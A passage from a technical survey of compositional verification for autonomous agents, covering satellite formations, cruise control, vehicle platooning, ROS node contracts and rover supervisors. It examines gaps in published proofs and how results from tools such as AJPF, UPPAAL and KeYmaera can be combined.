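AlwaysResponds: □(B<sub>lead</sub> informed(ag1, line) ⇒ ◇B<sub>lead</sub> maintaining(ag1)).

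Checking the agents separately could greatly reduce the number of states to check. The two separate checks needed only 1,853 states in total, 1,381 for the leader and 472 for a follower. A joint check of the leader and four followers would have 1,381 × 472⁴ states, or about 69 trillion, if every combination of their states could occur. The real number would be much smaller because the messages rule out most combinations.

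#### Carrying out the composition

Dennis and colleagues say that simple temporal and modal reasoning can combine these results, but they don't write out the proof. For the first formation, it would run as follows.

1. The leader sends a satellite its position p and the instruction to assume the line, without waiting for a reply.
2. Both messages arrive.
3. The satellite adopts p, and at some moment it is assuming the line with p as its position.
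4. By the follower property, and provided planning and execution succeed, the satellite eventually believes it has sent its report.
5. The report arrives, so the leader believes that the satellite is maintaining its position. This establishes AlwaysResponds for that satellite.
6. Once steps 1 to 5 have established AlwaysResponds for all four satellites, the leader property gives ◇B<sub>lead</sub> in_formation(line).

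Only steps 4 and 6 use published model-checking results. Step 1 seems clear from the leader's code, and AJPF could check it. The other steps need more work.

Steps 2 and 5 assume delivery in both directions, and when the formation changes, the order of delivery matters as well. A new position is useless if it arrives before the instruction to drop the old formation, because a satellite ignores a new position while it has one already:

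```
+position(X) : { ~B my_position_is(Y) } <- +my_position_is(X);
```

Step 3 depends on this plan, but no check covered it because the follower's environment never supplied a `position` message. The follower presumably began with the middle as its position, as in the single-satellite study. If it began without a position, it could never acquire one, and the follower property in step 4 was trivially true.

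Step 3 also requires the satellite to have its position and be assuming the line at the same moment. Proving ◇p and ◇q separately doesn't prove ◇(p ∧ q), since p may have stopped being true by the time q becomes true. The engineer has to show that the satellite keeps its position until the instruction arrives.

The follower results cover only the middle position of the line, not its left and right positions or the four corners of the square. Repeating the longer follower check for all seven positions would take about 25 minutes on the original laptop, if each took as long as the first. The satellites' names are less of a concern because all the satellites run the same code. The leader property assumes a response from every satellite, but the line appears to have only three positions for four satellites. In the printed code, the leader sends a satellite the message that it has no position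 only if the satellite requests one, and this request is missing from the leader's list of inputs. A better version of the property would require responses only from satellites with positions.

#### A change of formation

The follower's printed code suggests a more serious problem when the satellites move from the square to the line. A satellite that has reached its corner runs a clean-up plan, which deletes the belief that it is assuming a formation. When the leader then tells it to drop the square, it selects a plan that switches off its thrusters but doesn't delete its position. It would therefore ignore its new position in the line and drift, still believing that it was maintaining its corner. It would also have no reason to send a new report.

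The published listing omits some clean-up code that may prevent this fault. The leader's checks could not reveal it in any case, because AlwaysResponds excludes every run in which a satellite fails to respond. To rely on the last two results in the table, an engineer has to check a follower that receives `position` and `drop_formation` messages in the order the leader sends them.

#### From the leader's belief to a real formation

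A report such as `maintaining(ag1)` names the satellite but not its position. The leader concludes that a position is filled if it assigned a satellite there and that satellite has reported. If the leader has assigned `ag1` to the left and `ag1` is maintaining the middle, the leader will still believe that the left position is filled. Ruling this out requires a premise connecting the two agents' records:

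□((B<sub>lead</sub> position(ag1,p) ∧ B<sub>lead</sub> maintaining(ag1)) ⇒ B<sub>ag1</sub> maintaining(p)).

With this premise and accurate position sensors, the leader's belief implies that the satellites are in formation. The premise requires each satellite to hold its position after reporting, but the follower checks show only that a satellite believes it is in position when it reports. The follower program as printed has no plan for withdrawing a report if the satellite drifts away, so the first satellite to arrive may have left its position before the last one reports.

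### Mutual dependence and circular proofs

The leader needs reports from the followers, who need instructions from the leader, but the proof isn't circular because the leader sends its instructions whether or not anyone replies. *Model Checking and Modular Verification* (Grumberg and Long, 1994) justifies this pattern of proof, in which a component M satisfies an assumption A unconditionally, a second component M′ satisfies an assumption A′ if A is true, and M satisfies the desired property φ if A′ is true. In the satellite proof, M is the leader, M′ is the followers, A is the assumption that the instructions go out, and A′ is the assumption that the reports come back.

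Their proof uses a relation X ≼ Y, which means that Y can match every behaviour of X. The assumptions are themselves small models, so the three results become M ≼ A, A ∥ M′ ≼ A′ and M ∥ A′ ⊨ φ. Then

M ∥ M′ ≼ M ∥ M ∥ M′ ≼ M ∥ A ∥ M′ ≼ M ∥ A′.

The first step adds a second copy of M, which is safe because M running alongside a copy of itself can still do everything M can do. The second step replaces one copy of M with A, and the third replaces A ∥ M′ with A′. Since φ is true of M ∥ A′ and the relation preserves such properties, φ is also true of M ∥ M′.

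*Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (2026) has a rule of the same form for probabilistic systems. It is called a circular rule, although one of its premises requires a component to satisfy the first assumption without relying on the other component. The rule also has separate premises for the safety parts of the properties, and attaches fairness conditions to the premises about the full properties.

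#### Safety: no first failure

A proof is circular if each agent's guarantee depends on the other's. For safety properties, such a proof can be sound if each guarantee depends only on what the other agent did earlier.

Suppose two robots exchange maps, and each passes on an error only if the other has already sent one. Let e₁ mean that robot 1 is sending an error, and e₂ that robot 2 is. The two guarantees are

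¬(¬e₂ U e₁) and ¬(¬e₁ U e₂).

Under the first guarantee, robot 1 never sends an error unless robot 2 has sent one earlier. The second is the same with the robots exchanged. Together they imply □(¬e₁ ∧ ¬e₂), meaning that neither robot ever sends an error. The proof is by induction over time. If neither robot has sent an error before a given moment, the first guarantee rules out an error from robot 1 at that moment, and the second rules out one from robot 2.

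The word "earlier" is essential. The formulas □(e₁ ⇒ e₂) and □(e₂ ⇒ e₁) also make each robot's errors depend on the other's, but both are true if the robots send errors at the same moment. In an actual check of robot 1, the formula would refer to the errors it receives, and the deduction would need another premise that the radio link doesn't create errors.

#### Liveness: no failure at any moment

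Now suppose that two agents each send a message only after receiving one. For each agent, AJPF proves that receiving leads to sending, and the engineer assumes that messages arrive:

- □(B₁ rec ⇒ ◇B₁ sent) and □(B₂ rec ⇒ ◇B₂ sent)
- □(B₁ sent ⇒ ◇B₂ rec) and □(B₂ sent ⇒ ◇B₁ rec)

We cannot prove that both agents eventually send by arguing that each does so because the other does, since all four formulas are true of the run on which both agents wait forever. Induction does not help, because an agent that has not sent yet can still do so later. Only an infinite run as a whole can violate the property that an agent eventually sends, so there is no first moment of failure from which to derive a contradiction.

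The four formulas are consistent, so the test for contradictory premises doesn't detect this mistake. A temporal prover does if the engineer tries to derive `F sent`, because the silent run is a counterexample. The danger is greatest when someone combines the results informally and justifies each agent's assumption by the other's guarantee.

The simplest repair is to prove that one agent sends its first message unprompted, as the satellite leader does. More generally, engineers can order the promises so that each depends only on earlier ones. *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015) reviews several solutions. Amir Pnueli proposed a method for liveness based on well-founded induction, which relies on an ordering that cannot descend forever. Eugene Stark gave a rule for sets of liveness properties without circular dependencies, and Kenneth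 McMillan later introduced one that permits circular reasoning about liveness. The paper's own method constructs specifications in which components' liveness goals can depend on one another, but not circularly.

### Proofs at several levels

The satellite composition treats each agent as a single unit and leaves the message links out of the formal results. Engelfriet and colleagues include both the links and the components inside each agent. Their temporal multi-epistemic logic, with its separate operators for a component's input, internal and output knowledge, also lets an engineer write delivery as a formula. In simplified notation, the link from agent B to agent A is

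Y Out<sub>B</sub> information ⇒ In<sub>A</sub> information,

where Y means "at the previous moment". Whatever B offered as output at one moment is in A's input at the next. This makes delivery explicit, but it is a stronger assumption than the one for the rescue robots, because the message always takes exactly one step.

In their object-classification example, A needs B's view of the object. The proof that A receives it has four premises:

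1. A requests the information on its own initiative.
2. The request reaches B.
3. B answers any request it receives.
4. The answer reaches A.

The second and fourth are the two delivery links that the satellite composition has to add. The first prevents a circular dependence. B provides information only on request, so the proof could not begin if A also waited for a message before asking.

Each premise about an agent is then proved at the level below, from properties of the agent's components. For example, agent A makes its request because one component makes it proactive and another sends requests whenever it is proactive. At every level, a property may mention only the inputs and outputs of its component. If a programmer replaces the component that handles messages, the higher-level proofs remain valid as long as the new component has the same properties.

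Jonker and Treur had already verified the example for all 64 ways of making each agent proactive or reactive in observing, communicating and reasoning. They wrote those proofs by hand, and Engelfriet and colleagues name tool support as future work. The proofs also start from a logical specification of the agents. For a Gwendolen program, AJPF could supply the properties at the lowest level, and the engineer would only have to prove those at the levels above.

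### What agents could achieve with some strategy

AJPF checks what an agent does with the plans it has. A designer may first want to know whether any set of plans could achieve the goal. Alternating-time temporal logic expresses this with the formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩γ, which means that the agents in group C have a joint strategy that guarantees γ whatever everyone else does. Without such a strategy, no choice of plans can guarantee γ, but even if one exists, the programmer still has to show that the program follows it.

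Mikulski, Jamroga and Kurpiewski (2022), in *Towards Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability*, give an assume-guarantee rule for such claims. Their agents have imperfect information, so an agent's choice can depend only on its own local state. For each agent i in the group, the rule has two premises:

- Agent i has a strategy that achieves its goal ψᵢ in surroundings described by an assumption Aᵢ.
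- The modules connected to agent i satisfy Aᵢ. The engineer can include only its immediate neighbours or go several connections further.

The conclusion is that the whole group has a joint strategy for achieving all the goals ψᵢ together. As with random percepts, Aᵢ covers every input the real surroundings can produce, so a strategy that succeeds against Aᵢ also succeeds in the real system.

The rule suits agents whose goals are independent. Suppose the model of the searching robot lets it choose whether to report a human. The lifting robot can't succeed without the report, and the second premise can't guarantee the report because the searcher may not send it. The two robots may well have a successful joint strategy, but this rule cannot establish it. Giving the searcher a fixed program that always sends the report avoids the problem.

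Mikulski and colleagues tested the rule on an election with several voters and a coercer. Each voter chooses one of two candidates and decides whether to show the coercer her vote, and the coercer then decides whether to punish her. The property is that voter 1 has a strategy that ensures she is never punished unless she voted for candidate 1. The times below are for an approximate method that gave a conclusive answer whenever it finished within the two-hour limit.

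| Voters | States, whole system | Time | States, assume-guarantee | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 529 | under 0.1 s | 161 | under 0.1 s |
| 3 | about 12,200 | 0.8 s | 1,127 | under 0.1 s |
| 4 | about 279,000 | 30 s | 7,889 | 0.5 s |
| 5 | about 6.4 million | over 2 h | about 55,200 | 8 s |
| 6 | not completed | over 2 h | about 386,000 | 135 s |

Each additional voter multiplies the states of the whole system by about 23, and those of the assume-guarantee model by 7, so the rule slows the exponential growth but does not prevent it. The other voters still add states because the assumption simplifies only the coercer, who waits for voter 1's report and ignores whether the others have reported. Voter 1 can easily satisfy the property by voting for candidate 1, so the experiment is better evidence about model size than about the difficulty of finding strategies.

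*Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023) develops the approach into two schemes. It notes that earlier assume-guarantee rules for this kind of logic were designed for agents with perfect information. *STV+AGR* (2022), which describes a tool for such proofs, says the main difficulty is choosing the right assumptions. This is also the main difficulty with the satellites, where AlwaysResponds takes one line to write but depends on two radio links, a plan that no check covered, and a follower that AJPF examined in only one position.

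## Combining the agent proof with proofs about physics, timing and other software

An engineer can sometimes replace some assumptions with results already proved in other tools. A tool for hybrid systems can prove how far apart two cars must stay, and one for timed systems can prove how long a manoeuvre takes. But such a proof holds only if the decision-maker meets certain conditions, and the engineer has to show that the agent program meets all of them. The cruise control by Dennis and colleagues is a good test because a proof about the physics existed before they wrote the agent.

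### Two cars in one lane

Loos, Platzer and Nistor (2011), in *Adaptive Cruise Control*, proved that a car following another in a single lane never hits it. In their model each car has a position x, a speed v and an acceleration a, with the subscript f for the follower and l for the leader. No car can accelerate at more than A. Every car can brake at b or more, and none can brake harder than B. In slightly simplified notation, the model is this hybrid program:

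```
cars     = (control; motion)*
control  = leader ∥ follower
leader   = a_l := *; ?(-B ≤ a_l ≤ A)
follower =   (a_f := *; ?(-B ≤ a_f ≤ -b))
           ∪ (?Safe; a_f := *; ?(-B ≤ a_f ≤ A))
           ∪ (?(v_f = 0); a_f := 0)
motion   = for any time up to ε, while both speeds are ≥ 0:
           x' = v and v' = a for each car
```

Here `a := *` sets `a` to any value, `?` lets the program continue only if the condition after it is true, `∪` allows either of the programs it joins to run, and the star on the whole program repeats it any number of times. A prime marks a rate of change, so x' = v means that a car's position x changes at its speed v. After each decision the cars move for at most ε seconds, the longest reaction time, and then the controllers choose again.

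The leader can do anything its engine and brakes allow. The follower can brake at b or more at any time, choose any acceleration if `Safe` is true, or stay still if it has stopped. These are its only options, so the follower must brake if it is moving and `Safe` is false.

Loos and colleagues used the theorem prover KeYmaera to show that, if the following condition is true at the start, it remains true in every state the program can reach:

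x<sub>f</sub> < x<sub>l</sub> and x<sub>f</sub> + v<sub>f</sub>²/2b < x<sub>l</sub> + v<sub>l</sub>²/2B.

A car braking at rate b from speed v travels v²/2b before it stops. The condition therefore means that the follower would stop behind the leader if both cars braked now, the follower as weakly and the leader as hard as the model allows. Since `motion` can end at any moment up to ε, the result also covers the time between decisions. The web page for *Adaptive Cruise Control* provides the KeYmaera proof file.

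The researchers extended the result to any number of cars in a lane, and then to a highway where cars change lanes. Only the two-car proof depends on how the cars decide and move, so an engineer with a new controller needs to redo only that proof.

### The safe distance

The condition `Safe` allows for a follower that accelerates as hard as it can for ε seconds before it responds to the leader's braking. In that time it travels εv<sub>f</sub> + Aε²/2 and reaches the speed v<sub>f</sub> + Aε, from which it needs another (v<sub>f</sub> + Aε)²/2b to stop. Adding these distances and rearranging gives the published formula:

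x<sub>f</sub> + v<sub>f</sub>²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv<sub>f</sub>) < x<sub>l</sub> + v<sub>l</sub>²/2B.

The preprint by Dennis and colleagues reproduces this formula without the term εv<sub>f</sub>, the distance the follower covers at its original speed while it reacts. The term appears in both the conference paper and the technical report by Loos and colleagues, and the derivation needs it, so its absence is probably a copying error. The effect is large. Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with A = 2 m/s², b = 5 m/s², B = 8 m/s² and ε = 1 s:

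| | Original formula | Preprint |
|---|---|---|
| Follower's braking distance | 90 m | 90 m |
| Allowance for the reaction time | 1.4 × (1 + 30) = 43.4 m | 1.4 × 1 = 1.4 m |
| Leader's braking distance, subtracted | 56.25 m | 56.25 m |
| Gap must exceed | 77.15 m | 35.15 m |

A gap of 40 metres is safe according to the preprint, but if the leader brakes as hard as it can just as the follower starts to accelerate, the follower hits it about 3.5 seconds later, still travelling at about 19 m/s. AJPF cannot detect this error because it checks how the agent uses the percept `safe`, not how other software calculates it.

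### What the agent has to do

The single-lane agent believes `can_accelerate` if it believes `safe` and the driver is pressing neither pedal. Its main plans are:

```
+!at_speed_limit : { B can_accelerate } <- perf(accelerate), wait;
+!at_speed_limit : { ~B can_accelerate } <- *can_accelerate;
+at_speed_limit : { B can_accelerate, B at_speed_limit } <-
    perf(maintain_speed);
-safe : { ~B driver_brakes, ~B safe } <- perf(brake);
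```

The star in the second plan makes the agent wait until it believes `can_accelerate`. The trigger `-safe` occurs when the agent loses the belief `safe`. Two more plans respond to the driver's pedals, and the accelerator plan also requires the belief `safe`.

Dennis and colleagues used AJPF to prove

□(A accelerate ⇒ B safe),

and concluded that the agent obeys the constraints in the hybrid proof. Setting the follower's options beside this property shows that it covers only some of them:

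| Follower's option | What the agent must do | Does the property cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Brake at b or more, at any time | Brake within the reaction time if neither other option is open | No |
| Choose any acceleration, if `Safe` | Accelerate or hold its speed only at a safe distance | Accelerating, but not holding speed |
| Stay still, if stopped | Keep braking until the car has stopped | No |

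Suppose a programmer deleted the plan triggered by `-safe`. A car at the speed limit has `maintain_speed` as its last action. If the car in front slows down, the agent loses the belief `safe` and does nothing, so the car continues at 30 m/s until it hits the one in front. The property holds throughout because the last action is never `accelerate`.

The printed program does have a plan for braking, but the published property would hold without it. The requirement that the hybrid proof needs is closer to

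□(¬B safe ⇒ A brake).

This formula implies the published property, since `brake` and `accelerate` can't both be the last action. It is too strict before the agent's first action, so an engineer might check □(¬B safe ⇒ ◇(A brake ∨ B safe)) instead and use another tool to check the length of the delay.

The printed program appears to violate even this weaker formula. If the driver switches on the cruise control when the car is already too close, the agent has never believed `safe` and so cannot lose that belief. It waits for `can_accelerate` without braking. The hybrid proof covers such a start only if the follower brakes. In the numerical example, this means starting with a gap between 33.75 and 77.15 metres. Adding a plan that brakes whenever the agent has the goal `at_speed_limit` and does not believe `safe` would fix this problem.

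### Completing the collision proof

A proof that the agent-controlled car never hits the one in front needs five premises:

| Premise | Statement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | If the agent does not believe `safe`, it commands braking | AJPF, still to be checked |
| Perception | If the agent believes `safe`, then `Safe` was true at the latest measurement it has processed | sensors and calculation |
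| Actuation | Braking is at least b until the car stops, and no command takes the acceleration outside the range from −B to A | control system |
| Timing | The response to each measurement takes effect within ε of the previous measurement | timing analysis |
| Start | The two cars satisfy the condition that KeYmaera proved | assumption |

The argument looks at each measurement in turn.

1. If `Safe` is true, any command is acceptable. By the actuation premise, the acceleration stays within the permitted range, and by the timing premise, the car can respond to the next measurement within ε.
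2. If `Safe` is false, the perception premise implies that the agent does not believe `safe` once it has processed the measurement.
3. By the decision premise, the agent then commands braking, and by the actuation premise, the car brakes at b or more until it stops.
4. The follower therefore always does something that the hybrid program allows, so the condition remains true and the cars do not collide.

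The perception premise only rules out a false report that the distance is safe. A sensor that wrongly reports an unsafe distance makes the car brake unnecessarily. This proof allows that, although the braking might cause trouble for the car behind.

The timing premise must cover both the interval between measurements and the delay in responding. If the car measures the distance every half second and its brakes respond half a second later, ε is one second. In the numerical example, another tenth of a second would add about 4.5 metres to the required gap. AJPF can't establish any of this because its formulas can't express deadlines. *Efficiency Analysis of Formally Verified Adaptive Cruise Controllers* (Loos, Witmer and colleagues, 2013) studies the related trade-off for cars that receive updates by radio. A longer timeout makes an update more likely to arrive, but reduces the maximum safe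 acceleration.

Step 4 also has a small formal gap. In the hybrid program, a new acceleration takes effect as soon as the controller chooses it. A real command takes effect partway through the interval, so the acceleration can change between two measurements. The safe distance still allows for this because its derivation assumes the hardest acceleration throughout ε, but a complete formal proof would have to add the delay to the KeYmaera model. The model also treats cars as points on a straight lane. Adding the car's length to x<sub>f</sub> accounts for its size, but Loos and colleagues leave curved lanes and inaccurate sensors to future work.

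For roads with several lanes, Dennis and colleagues wrote an agent that follows the UK Highway Code and keeps left unless it is overtaking. Model checking with AJPF showed that the agent changes lane to either side only if it believes that side is safe. In the highway proof, a car can enter a lane only at a safe distance from the cars ahead and behind, and it counts as being in both lanes until it has finished moving across. The belief `safe_right` must therefore depend on the distances to both the car ahead and the car behind in the new lane. During the move, the agent must also keep a safe distance from the cars ahead in both lanes. The lane-changing agent, as published, has no plans for controlling speed, so an engineer would have to merge it with the single-lane agent and check the combined program.

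### Platoons: decisions in one tool, timing in another

The cruise-control study leaves timing to the hybrid proof. Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, verify timing separately, for lines of vehicles that automatically follow a manually driven leader. To join in the middle, a vehicle sends the leader a request. The leader tells the vehicle behind the chosen position to increase its gap from about 5 to 17 metres, then sends the joining vehicle an agreement. The joining driver steers into the lane, and the Gwendolen agent then switches the speed control to automatic. The agent switches the steering to automatic once the vehicle in front is less than 20 metres away.

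Checking one agent with AJPF took about 12 hours, so checking a whole platoon that way was impractical. The researchers used AJPF to check the decisions of a single follower, and UPPAAL, a model checker for timed automata (state machines with clocks), to check the whole platoon. The UPPAAL model replaces each agent program with an automaton that represents only its inputs and outputs. UPPAAL checked the properties of a leader and three followers in less than three seconds.

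| Tool | Property |
|---|---|
| AJPF | A vehicle that never believes it has the leader's agreement never starts to change lane |
| AJPF | A vehicle that never believes it is close enough to the one in front never switches to automatic steering |
| UPPAAL | When a vehicle has received the agreement, the vehicle behind the chosen position has already opened the gap |
| UPPAAL | Joining takes between 50 and 90 seconds |
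| UPPAAL | Leaving takes between 30 and 50 seconds |

The verified time limits do not match the durations that Kamali and colleagues give in the text, which are 20 ± 5 seconds for changing lane and 10 ± 5 seconds each for changing the gap and for closing up to the vehicle in front. With these durations, joining takes 30 to 70 seconds, because it involves changing lane once, closing up once and changing the gap twice. Leaving takes 20 to 40 seconds, because it involves changing lane once and changing the gap once. If changing the gap takes 20 ± 5 seconds, both totals match the verified limits exactly, so the UPPAAL model probably used that value.

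The word "never" in the AJPF properties also matters when someone combines them with other results. Suppose a vehicle changes lane and receives the agreement a minute later. The first property is true of this run, because the vehicle does eventually believe it has the agreement. AJPF would still expose such a program, since it also explores the run on which the agreement never arrives. A theorem prover has only the formula, so a deduction needs the stronger version, which Kamali and colleagues also print:

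□(G platoon ⇒ (¬A change_lane W B agreement)),

where p W q means that p remains true unless q becomes true. Combined with the UPPAAL property about the gap, this should show that vehicles change lane only into an open gap. The deduction needs one more premise: that an agent believes `agreement` only if its automaton has reached the state that represents receiving it. In the AJPF check, the agreement arrives at random, whether or not a leader has sent it.

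### Does the automaton cover the agent code?

Kamali and colleagues prove that if AJPF verifies the agent properties in an untimed model of the surroundings, and UPPAAL verifies the timing properties with automata in place of the agents, then the real system has both sets of properties. The proof relies on the claim that, because the agent programs contain no clocks, the automata have exactly the same timed behaviour as the programs.

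The researchers built the automata by hand. To link them to the code, they extracted temporal formulas from the automata and used AJPF to check that the code satisfied them. How much this check establishes depends on the formulas. For example, "after the agreement, the agent eventually changes lane" shows that the code does something the automaton does. A safety result requires that the automaton can do everything the code does, so the formulas must rule out every message and command that the automaton leaves out.

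The published description suggests three places to look for differences:

- The leader automaton handles only one request at a time, which Kamali and colleagues call a simplification. If the leader's code can accept a second request during the first, UPPAAL has not checked what happens when two vehicles join together.
- The leader automaton waits only for the longest expected joining time and then has the gap closed. The printed follower code waits for `changed_lane` without a time limit. A slow driver might therefore still be moving across as the gap closes, while the agent still believes it has permission.
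- The automaton treats the agent's reasoning as instantaneous. If the program takes a second over each decision, the upper time limits may be wrong.

If the automaton lacks something the code can do, a safety property or time limit that UPPAAL has verified may not hold for the real platoon. If the automaton allows more than the code does, those results remain valid, but a vehicle that can join the platoon in the model may be unable to in practice. Kamali and colleagues plan to generate the automata from the code with AJPF, which would replace the hand-built link between the two.

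### Adding space to the platoon

*Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018) adds a controller that checks whether the next lane is free. Each vehicle has a reservation, which is the stretch of road it occupies plus its braking distance. Before changing lane, it claims a stretch of the new lane, much like using a turn signal. The controller turns the claim into a reservation only if the claim overlaps no other vehicle's claim or reservation.

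The safety requirement is that two vehicles' reservations never overlap. The researchers reuse an earlier proof of this in the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL. The proof assumes that vehicles keep their distance from those in front and behind, and that no vehicle turns a claim into a reservation while a potential collision exists. The new controller satisfies the second assumption, about changing lanes, for vehicles in the platoon, but the proof still has to assume it for all other traffic.

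The distance assumption is hard to reconcile with a platoon. At a deceleration of 5 m/s², a vehicle can stop within the normal gap of 5 metres only at speeds up to about 7 m/s (25 km/h). At motorway speed, each vehicle's braking distance extends far beyond the vehicle in front, so the reservations overlap even in normal operation. A definition that also counted the braking distance of the vehicle in front, as the condition by Loos and colleagues does, would avoid this overlap. An engineer would then have to check that the Isabelle/HOL proof still applies.

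Kamali and colleagues used UPPAAL to show that a platoon with four followers cannot deadlock, that vehicles can still join and leave, and that the time limits are unchanged. They did not run AJPF again, because the new controller exchanges messages with the agent in the same order as before. But they mention minor changes to the agent program, and the new controller can send the agent an `abort` message that does not appear in the printed code from 2016. If `abort` is a new input, the interface has changed and AJPF has to check the agent again. The two lemmas that justify combining the spatial and timing results have only proof sketches.

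### Contracts for robots built from many nodes

A robot's software may consist of dozens of programs. In the Robot Operating System, each program is a node, and nodes exchange messages through named channels called topics. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) gives each node a contract in first-order logic. Under the contract, if the node's input satisfies an assumption A, the node eventually produces an output that satisfies a guarantee G.

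For nodes in a chain, where each node's output is the next one's input, the rule for combining contracts is essentially

from A₁ ⇒ ◇G₁, …, Aₙ ⇒ ◇Gₙ and G₁ ⇒ A₂, …, Gₙ₋₁ ⇒ Aₙ, conclude A₁ ⇒ ◇Gₙ.

A further rule covers a node whose output goes to several others. The stopping mechanism in Safe-ROS, by Benjumea and colleagues, can serve as an example, although its designers did not write contracts for it:

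| Node | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Scan reader | the laser measures less than 5 cm | it sends `too_close` |
| Agent | `too_close` arrives | it sends a stop request |
| Interceptor | a stop request arrives | it sends speed zero |

Each node's guarantee is the next node's assumption, so the rule implies that if the laser measures less than 5 cm, the interceptor eventually sends speed zero. As in the cruise-control proof, "eventually" is too weak, because it sets no deadline and the conclusion would be true even if a command to drive forward followed immediately.

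Engineers write the contracts in the ROS Contract Language, which also links the logical variables to topics. A contract for the interceptor would look roughly like this:

```
node interceptor {
  inputs( stop : BOOL )
  outputs( speed : REAL )
  topics( bool gwendolen_control matches(in.stop),
          float64 wheel_speed matches(out.speed) )
  assume( stop == TRUE )
  guarantee( speed == 0 )
}
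```

A tool checks the syntax and can generate runtime monitors from the guarantees. The calculus checks that the contracts fit together, but several other links depend on the engineer's judgement.

The method starts with engineers simplifying the robot's network of nodes by hand. Luckcuck and colleagues allow them to leave out nodes from libraries that have proved reliable in wide use, and give the navigation package `move_base` as an example. The Safe-ROS robot also uses `move_base`, which in simulation took the robot so close to obstacles that the safety agent often had to intervene. The researchers adjusted the package's settings to keep its paths out of unsafe areas. Wide use is therefore weak evidence that a package will be reliable on a particular robot in a particular building.

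The link between a contract and the proof about its node can also be informal. Engineers choose a method for each node, such as model checking, theorem proving or testing, and use the contract as a guide. Luckcuck and colleagues say that formal links from first-order logic to every method are outside the scope of their work. For a Gwendolen agent, the missing link is fairly easy to write down. AJPF can prove □(B too_close ⇒ ◇A stop_moving). To derive the agent's contract, an engineer must add that an incoming `too_close` message produces the belief, and that the action `stop_moving` sends the stop request.

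### The rovers, and what each tool's result means

Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover*, show how much such links matter. Their simulated Mars rover patrols three waypoints. It has to skip any with high radiation, and keep its arm and mast closed in strong wind. The researchers verified different parts with different tools:

- AJPF checked the Gwendolen agent. For each waypoint, such as A, it verified that whenever the agent commands a move there, it eventually believes `at(A)`.
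- Dafny checked a model of how the agent responds to its surroundings. The modelled rover takes no action until its wheels, arm and mast are ready, and is never at waypoint B when radiation there is high.
- The model checker FDR4 checked the messages between the agent's commands and the hardware, using a model in the process language CSP. One property is that whenever the arm's client program sends a goal, it eventually receives a result.

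Combining the AJPF and CSP results requires a premise that a successful result arrives and produces the belief `at(A)`. The agent needs a reply from the wheels before it can know it has arrived, but the software also allows a client to cancel a task, so "result" need not mean that the wheels reached the waypoint. The Dafny model represents decisions that the Gwendolen program also makes, so a proof about the model applies to the rover only if the model and the program choose the same waypoints. Cardoso and colleagues leave it to future work to link the results.

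Luckcuck and colleagues summarise an earlier study of an inspection rover in which the team had to choose between detail and scale. With the contract language CoCoSpec, the team could not verify the path planner on grids larger than 4 by 4. Their proofs in Event-B, a method based on refining abstract models, covered grids of any size, but only for a simplified planner that may have been less accurate.

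Even when two tools use the same word, their results can refer to different things:

| Tool | What its results describe | What an engineer must add to combine them |
|---|---|---|
| AJPF | the agent's beliefs and last action at the end of each reasoning cycle | how messages become beliefs, and actions become messages |
| UPPAAL | states and clocks of automata | which state matches which belief, and how long the agent takes |
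| KeYmaera | positions and speeds at every instant | which command produces which acceleration, and after what delay |
| FDR4 | sequences of events | what each event means for the physical robot |
| Dafny | the result of each call to a piece of code | that the calls happen, when, and in what order |

### Verifying only a supervisor

Safe-ROS avoids most of these links by verifying the small agent that can stop the robot and leaving the navigation software unverified. The nuclear industry calls such a component a safety instrumented function. This approach suits hazards that an engineer can state as a simple rule, such as keeping a minimum distance. The navigation software can then change without affecting the agent's proof if the interface stays the same.

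The proof is smaller, but it still has to connect the agent's requests to the motion of the wheels. In the Dafny model of the interceptor, a stop request only sets a flag, which takes effect when the next speed command arrives. If the navigation software sends nothing more, the interceptor never sends speed zero, and the wheels may continue to follow the last command they received. The engineer would have to assume that speed commands keep arriving, or have the interceptor send speed zero as soon as it receives a stop request.

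The model and the description of the running node also differ on when the robot can move again. In the model, the flag stays set until a message with the value "false" arrives, but the agent code printed in the paper only sends "true". Benjumea and colleagues write that normal driving resumes when no new stop requests arrive. If the running node has a rule for resuming, the Dafny proof does not cover it.

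The agent's verified property, □(B too_close ⇒ ◇B stopped), has a similar weakness after the first stop. The printed program adds the belief `stopped` and has no plan for removing it, so the formula is true at every later obstacle, whether or not the agent sends another request. Replacing the belief with the action `stop_moving` would not help, because it is the agent's only action and would remain its last action after the first stop. A plan that removes `stopped` when the obstacle is gone would make AJPF check each encounter.

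The 5 cm threshold is enough only if the robot can stop within that distance. If it takes 0.1 seconds to react and brakes at 1 m/s², it can do so only from speeds up to about 0.23 m/s. At higher speeds it hits the obstacle even if the agent and the interceptor work perfectly, so the proof needs a speed limit, which the interceptor as modelled does not enforce.

The supervisor also has to keep working when the navigation fails. In the prototype, both use the same laser, computer and wheels, so a faulty laser could give both the navigation and the agent wrong readings. Benjumea and colleagues intend to separate the two systems, ideally with different computers and redundant sensors. They also note that stopping is not always safe, for example if the robot stops near a hazard. A supervisor that had to move the robot somewhere safer would need to choose a route, and its proof would again depend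 on maps, positions and working motors.

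## Restricting the modelled environment and monitoring the restriction

A supervisor such as the one in Safe-ROS has so few percepts that AJPF can try every combination. Each further yes-or-no percept doubles the number of combinations, so a larger agent soon becomes impractical to check. Engineers can restrict the modelled environment to the combinations they expect in practice. The verification result applies to the real system only while its environment stays within the restriction, so a second program, the monitor, has to check this while the system runs.

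### What a restriction saves

In an unstructured environment, the cruise-control agent's four percepts give 2⁴ = 16 possible sets of inputs at every action. If the driver never presses both pedals at once, AJPF can skip the four sets that contain both `driver_brakes` and `driver_accelerates`, which leaves 12. If the driver also accelerates only when it is safe, 10 remain: two with the driver accelerating and eight without. Over three actions, there are then 1,000 possible input sequences instead of 4,096.

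A model with such restrictions is a structured environment. Restricting the environment reduces the model checker's search, unlike writing an assumption into the formula.

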